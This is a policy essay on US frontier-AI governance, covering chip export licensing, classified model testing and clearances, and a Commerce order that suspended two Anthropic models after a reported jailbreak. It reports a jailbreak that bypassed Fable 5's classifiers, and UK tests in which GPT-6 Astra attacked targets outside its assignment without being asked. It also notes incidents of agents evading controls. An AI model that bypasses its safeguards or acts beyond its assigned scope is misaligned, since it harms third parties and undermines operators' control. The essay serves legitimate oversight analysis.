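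In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, though one generation behind Nvidia's best. In January, a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chips and that their customers have adequate security.

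The public learned how BIS had applied this policy only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of a congressional committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to release the licensing records. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, the records show that companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and that BIS approved 879,000. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, nearly a third. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

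None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, Lau and colleagues report. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The licences therefore probably gave Chinese developers little extra computing power in those months. Since the US government had already approved the sales, the licence conditions, the companies' own decisions or a lack of demand in China presumably held the chips back.

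The administration used its legal authority to allow more trade than its predecessor had, and it did not neglect any clear legal duty in doing so. This shows the weakness of a safeguard that only one government can provide. When that government allows a sale, a state or an ally that considers the decision reckless cannot block the sale by refusing a licence.

Enforcement was also uneven. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a *New York Times* account that Lau and colleagues summarize. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia chief executive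 Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

A week before the listing, BIS had finally restricted rented computing through an interim rule dated November 16. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and it applies to the combined computing of linked data centres. At 40% of their top speed in ordinary 16-bit training, 750 H100s would need around ten years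 to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model in a single data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need one.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited this kind of renting since 2023, but it had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill extending its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

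### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Only Congress can make the executive branch use its export powers. Its best opportunity is the annual defence authorization bill, which presidents rarely veto. A year earlier, the Senate had passed a requirement that chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

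The MATCH Act and two other chip bills were candidates for the 2027 defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China and let Congress block licences for weaker ones. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The ban would have lasted 18 months under the July version, but a November redraft made it permanent and also covered remote access.

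The House passed its defence bill on July 22. By mid-October the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The Nvidia scandal then led leaders of both parties to support adding chip restrictions. The White House had opposed the bills in the summer, but by November it was suggesting changes to them without endorsing them. On December 3 the chip measures were still under consideration, and negotiators had not published a final text. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65% in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

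A flat ban on exporting the best chips would restrain a president much more than a congressional power to block individual licences. The ban would bind the executive branch until Congress changed the law, whereas Congress would block a licence by joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Trump vetoed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A ban would also need enforcing, and both parties say that BIS is short of experts, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

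## Classified testing and security clearances

Before a government can decide whether a model is too dangerous to export or release, someone has to find out what the model can do. Most of that work requires skilled people, computing power and access to the model. Some of it also requires classified information, and a person normally needs a US government security clearance to see American secrets.

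### Which tests need secrets

A tester typically asks a model for help with something dangerous and then judges the answer, which is often the harder part. If a model explains how to design a nuclear weapon, a good physicist can say whether the explanation is plausible, but only a weapons designer can say whether the design would work. The designer can't share that verdict freely, because confirming that a design is right reveals secret information.

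US law treats nuclear secrets more strictly than other secrets. Information normally becomes classified when an official decides that its release would harm national security, and officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act has a separate category, Restricted Data, for information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and about the production of nuclear material. This information is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it, even if a private person worked it out alone.

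In 1979 the government relied on this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had used unclassified sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The rule still makes it risky for outsiders to test what AI models know about nuclear weapons. A state laboratory might create Restricted Data by writing the answer key to a thorough exam.

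The boundary between public and classified information is less clear for other weapons. Most of the relevant biology is in scientific journals, but governments keep secret much of what they know about foreign weapons programmes and gaps in their own defences.

| What the test asks | What the tester must know | Does it need secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a practice network? | How to build the network and track the attack | No |
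| Does an AI agent break the limits its operator set? | How to read long records of its actions | No |
| Does the model give sound advice on dual-use chemistry? | Expert chemistry | Mostly not |
| Could it help attack a particular military system? | How that system and its defences work | Usually |
| Is its advice on nuclear weapon design correct? | How real weapons work | Yes, Restricted Data |

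Tests that don't need classified information can still be difficult. Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluation researcher, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older methods checked whether the agent had booked the right flight and could miss a serious mistake along the way, according to the AP report carried in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Fixing this takes good researchers, whom a state or a university could hire.

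Officials can sometimes turn a secret into a tool that people without clearances can use. In August 2025, Anthropic described a filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. A developer could keep using such a filter if the agency stopped cooperating, but would have trouble updating it. The filter also doesn't measure how much a model knows about weapons.

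### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives the central role in federal testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order directs the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

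A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of power grids or banks, get the model early so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The developer and the government choose them together.

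Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which could be weeks before the public release. Press accounts often describe them as coming before the public release. A month is not long to examine a model that may behave differently when users give it new tools. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

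Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but this does not limit officials' powers under other laws.

The classified threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave excellent advice on pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service says there would be further gaps if major developers don't participate, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models on federal systems could make those systems a target.

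The order directs CISA to help state and local authorities obtain defensive cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But it provides for sharing the test assessments of those models only with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A state could therefore receive a model to defend its networks without learning what the NSA found when testing it.

### A framework that outsiders cannot check

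The White House said on August 3, 2026, that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not name the people who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

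The framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The public cannot tell whether the reviewers found anything or OpenAI changed the model in response.

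The government has good reasons to keep the exact test tasks secret. If they were published, attackers would learn what the NSA considers hardest to defend against, and developers could train their models to score well. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who runs the tests and how a developer can dispute a result.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error.

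The order is not entirely clear on this point. It requires several agencies to determine the threshold, then states that the NSA director will make "such a determination" after consulting others. IAPS, a think tank, takes this to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models cross it. On that reading, the director has somewhat less power than the federation suggests, though the NSA still helps set the threshold it applies.

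The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the standards institute NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or water company could find out whether it could qualify.

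The proposal would probably catch some technical errors and reduce any suspicion that developers influence the results. It would do less to protect testing from a change in national policy, because the centres rely on federal sponsors and could not continue classified work against the government's wishes. In many cases the sponsor is the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA.

### The decline of the civilian testing centre

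Before the order, the main federal tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre already had a way to use government secrets. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to renegotiated ones with earlier partners. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies took part through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Unlike the NSA,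 it had also published some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources but, according to Gizmodo, identified the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

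Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, then asked Cairncross to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), refers only to "reports" of the instruction, although it is sometimes taken as confirmation.

The centre later stopped publishing its research, which is better evidence. The Associated Press reported this in November and said that Congress had begun asking why in August. Nobody has published the instruction to stop, so it is unclear whether it was a formal order or how long it was meant to last.

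The pause covers only part of the centre's work. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Such guidance is useful to developers, but a state legislator can't learn from it what a particular model can do.

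The centre has other problems. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and his predecessor had lasted only days. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political officials could soften the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

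### Who can get a clearance

In the United States, the executive branch decides who gets a clearance. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant. Investigators interview people who know the applicant, examine criminal and financial records, and search government files, including those of the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Even a person with a clearance may see a particular secret only if their work requires it.

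Courts rarely interfere with the government's decisions about security clearances. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base that serviced missile submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance, partly because of past criminal convictions, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan asked the board that reviews federal dismissals to examine the Navy's reasons. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure but not whether the refusal was justified. Justice Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". He said that the president's power to control access to secrets comes from his role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

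The ruling has limits. The Court said Congress might provide otherwise, and a few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, it let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. But a lawsuit takes time, and someone who loses a clearance normally has to stop classified work at once.

A president can also withdraw clearances from a group of people. In April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. It also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. A private firm that tested AI models with cleared staff would run the same risk if it angered the White House.

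A company needs its own facility clearance to take on classified work, which requires a sponsor and senior managers who hold clearances. The government also reviews any foreign ownership, control or influence. A company under foreign control may have to limit its owner's influence, for example by transferring the owner's voting rights to cleared American citizens. Investment funds from Gulf states have bought minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government can examine these stakes, though they don't necessarily amount to control. The rules would be a larger obstacle for a British-owned testing company seeking classified work in the United States.

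### What this means for a state auditor

A state needs federal help to obtain clearances for its staff. Executive Order 13549, which President Obama signed in 2010, created a programme for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal governments and private companies. Federal agencies can sponsor people from these organisations for access, usually at the Secret level. A governor can see classified information without a background investigation after signing a nondisclosure agreement. In each case, federal officials choose what to share.

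If California hired a former NSA expert to audit frontier developers, she would have no access to the agency's files unless a federal agency agreed to sponsor her in the new job. Even then, she couldn't share classified findings with a supervisor who lacked a clearance, describe them in a public report or use them in open court to defend an order against a developer. The private auditors that some state laws call for would face the same restrictions.

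The auditor could check without classified information whether a developer had run the tests it promised, whether it had acted on the results and whether its security matched its published plan. A state might also require a developer to disclose whether it had submitted a model to the federal process. OpenAI's announcement about Astra suggests that participation need not be secret, though a nondisclosure agreement with the government could restrict disclosure.

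### Foreign researchers and staff vetting

Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, who generally cannot get an American clearance. Executive Order 12968 limits clearances to US citizens, so even permanent residents are excluded, although the deemed-export rule treats them like citizens. An agency can grant limited access to a foreigner with rare expertise. Under contractor rules, that access stops at the Secret level and excludes intelligence information and Restricted Data, the secrets that weapons tests are most likely to involve.

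Engineers without clearances might be unable to learn what a classified test found, even if they trained the model. A cleared colleague could tell them to make the model refuse a certain kind of request, but might not be able to explain why or show them the failed test, which would make the flaw harder to fix. The developer could hire more cleared citizens, but it would be competing with other employers for a small group of specialists. An employee who learned of a danger through classified work could also lawfully warn fewer people about it.

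Clearances are also meant to keep spies and thieves away from valuable things. A state or a company can do much of this vetting itself. Operators of American nuclear power plants vet their own workers under NRC rules. They verify identity, employment and education, check credit records, assess psychological fitness and watch for worrying changes in behaviour. They also send fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-records check. A state could require most of these steps for anyone who can copy a frontier model's weights. It could also obtain FBI checks if it passed a law that met federal requirements.

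Federal law limits how private employers can vet applicants. It bars most of them from using lie detectors and generally forbids rejecting an applicant because of national origin. Employers also can't see intelligence files, so an ordinary background check probably wouldn't reveal that an applicant's former colleague worked for a foreign intelligence service, even if the FBI knew.

Developers can make up for some of this by giving each employee less power, for instance by requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights. This also helps against an employee who passed every check and later changed sides.

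### How well Britain's testers can do the job

UK AISI is the strongest foreign candidate to take over American testing. It has a larger budget than CAISI, tests models before release and publishes many of its results.

In April 2026 the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control, that it estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders to notice and respond, so the result is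 a better guide to the danger for poorly protected companies than for well-defended ones.

The UK government's test of GPT-6 Astra examined whether the model stayed within its instructions. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version and switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other organizations rely on. A model without its classifiers is closer to what a thief would have after stealing the weights than to what customers get.

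These tests took a great deal of skill and access but apparently no American secrets. For tests that do need secrets, Britain has many of its own. It has a signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and a military research centre at Porton Down that studies chemical and biological weapons. It also designs nuclear warheads and exchanges nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement. No US state has anything comparable. However, if a British test relied on American secrets, Britain couldn't publish those secrets and might only be able to warn the developer and allied governments privately.

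### The dispute over access

UK AISI's reliance on developers' cooperation became a problem on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving the institute access. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model.

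Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Mint reports that the official also said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro.

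The request, as reported, set an order of testing and did not permanently exclude Britain. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which would fit a rule that American testers go first. But the order can matter. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in September, launched on September 22. If British testers still lacked access by then, they could have tested it only after customers had started using it.

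The White House had reversed its position by October 11 after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a *Telegraph* report described in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher writes that the White House had ordered the companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Politico described a request, not an order, and Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision when the model launched, so the reason for the restriction remains uncertain.

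The next day Narayan said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. He conceded that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

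The interruption was short, and the institute recovered at least some of its access. Still, the US government apparently restricted a foreign tester's access without passing a law or going to court. Developers depend on that government for contracts and export permissions, so they have reason to comply with informal requests. Britain could reduce this risk by legally requiring companies that operate or sell there to give the institute access. It would have the most leverage over London-based Google DeepMind and much less over a model offered only to Americans.

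### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Commission already has the legal power that UK AISI lacks. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the model complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

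The Commission could not have used Article 92 of the EU AI Act to test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organizations. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission will usually examine a model after its release, while UK AISI tries to examine models before release. After release, the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but this is less useful if the developer has already published the weights.

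The Commission also has less secret information to work with. It can handle classified documents, but the EU's treaties let member states withhold information if they believe disclosure would harm their essential security interests. France, the only member with nuclear weapons, could therefore refuse to help the Commission write or mark an exam that tests AI models on nuclear weapons.

The Commission can buy much of the expertise it needs on cyber and chemical risks. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks from general-purpose models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is far less than the models cost to train, but the contractors can reuse their tests on each new model.

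### Tests that anyone qualified could build

A test can be secret without being classified. Testers often hide their questions to keep them out of a model's training data, since a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score. This requires good security, but testers don't need security clearances to do it.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI, shows how such a test can work. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, where the same answer might help someone develop a drug or a poison. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

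More worryingly, the models often identified that a question could have a dangerous use and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The accuracy figures alone don't show that a novice could make a weapon, because that also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

Scale publishes DualChem's results but withholds the test data so that developers can't train on it. The federal government asked for a chemistry benchmark and contributed expertise on weapons risks, but Scale says it could repeat the work in other fields. A state, a university or the European Commission could commission something similar, but would probably choose some of the wrong questions if nobody with access to intelligence could tell them which chemical steps hold weapon-makers back.

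Jake Taylor, who set up the federal centre at NIST, wants testing to be more open than this. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Outsiders can find mistakes in a public benchmark and reproduce the results. But if all the questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, sample questions and the results, and keep the remaining questions private. Several governments could then run the same test on the same model, which would make it harder for any one of them to hide a bad result.

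## Emergency orders to stop a model

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. A developer can withdraw its own model, but a government may want to force the developer to stop within hours or days, long before officials could finish an investigation or write a general rule. An emergency order might cover serving the model to customers, training it (using large amounts of computing to create or improve it), and running it internally, as when the developer's staff use it to write software.

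The laws a government can use depend on whether it wants to stop a developer from serving a model, training it, or using it internally. Serving involves transactions with customers, many of them abroad, so a government can use trade law or market regulation. Training and internal use happen on computers that the developer owns or rents, often with no customer involved, so a government needs power over the company or over the building that houses the computers.

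### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its requests and sent those about subjects such as hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend computer networks. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

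At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

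Legally, Americans could have kept using both models, but they lost access because of a technical limit at one company. A developer that could verify its customers' citizenship could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, so officials would need some other power to take the model offline completely. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that nothing stopped an American user from passing a model's answers to a foreigner.

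The order did not stop training, and it affected internal use only by excluding foreign staff. It also cut off UK AISI, which had been evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). UK AISI is the best foreign body for measuring the risk that the US order was meant to contain.

### What the two sides said about the danger

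David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side. He said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The legal reason in Lutnick's letter was the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

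Anthropic replied on June 12 that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), names Amazon as the source of the report and adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models.

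If those tests are right, Russian or Chinese intelligence would have gained very little from this jailbreak. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has published no evidence against it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

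There may also have been reasons that neither side has fully explained. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. The company was also in a feud with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which makes favouritism hard to rule out but doesn't prove it.

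Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it gives an adversary something new and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability, even one that other models share. Anthropic's defence addresses only the first ground. In favour of the second, broader ground, Hoefer argues that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument would be strong if the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but it is weak if, as Anthropic claims, the jailbreak only produced something that several rival models could already do.

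### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. They included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so some of the people best placed to fix the model had been barred from using it for two weeks. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

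He lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to recall the model.

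Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to discover. A government could use such scores to decide when to intervene, although the companies designing them have a stake in that decision.

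Nobody outside the talks knows whether the new classifier or the promises persuaded Lutnick. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked him what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether he had tested other developers' models against the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The order seems to have influenced other developers. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to. Kessler made the connection fairly plain in July, when he was asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that skip the voluntary review in Executive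 Order 14409, S&P Global reports. This gives developers a strong reason to accept the review, though they may still refuse it.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in listed countries will get an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that risk, given the models' reported abilities. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country. Such a restriction covers, for example, a Canadian programmer with no obvious connection to Russian military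 intelligence.

The House members also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency and public-notice process that they believe section 4817 requires. Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need the same approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments as ordinary licences. This lets Commerce issue the letters quickly, but it also leaves out the officials most likely to question a hasty one.

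The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

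Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code for a computer to run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code. Commerce might argue that a rival could distil a model by collecting its answers, but distillation also takes a lot of effort and reconstructs something the user never received. The comparison is good, though it applies only to foreigners inside the United States.

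Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If equipment for cyberattacks is a controlled item, an answer explaining how to build or operate it might qualify, and developers clearly do release their models' answers. The Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items those answers would help someone make.

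Rozenshtein called the authority "facially plausible", which does not mean he thought Commerce would have won. He thinks the law fits model weights best, but a rule on weights would cover only the few employees who handle them. He also doubts that remote use is an export. He argues that a ban on all foreign users would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. So Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Commerce's case was probably strongest for staff with access to the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, whom Commerce most wanted to cut off.

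On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington over the order. Legion had built Fable 5 into its products and had developers working from Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the export statute and that no export classification covered models hosted in the cloud. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic was not a party, and no judge ruled on the order.

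Future challengers would face the same difficulty, because an order can achieve its purpose in two weeks and a lawsuit often takes months. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a company generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce could therefore send another such letter, and most developers would probably comply before challenging it.

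### The Defense Production Act

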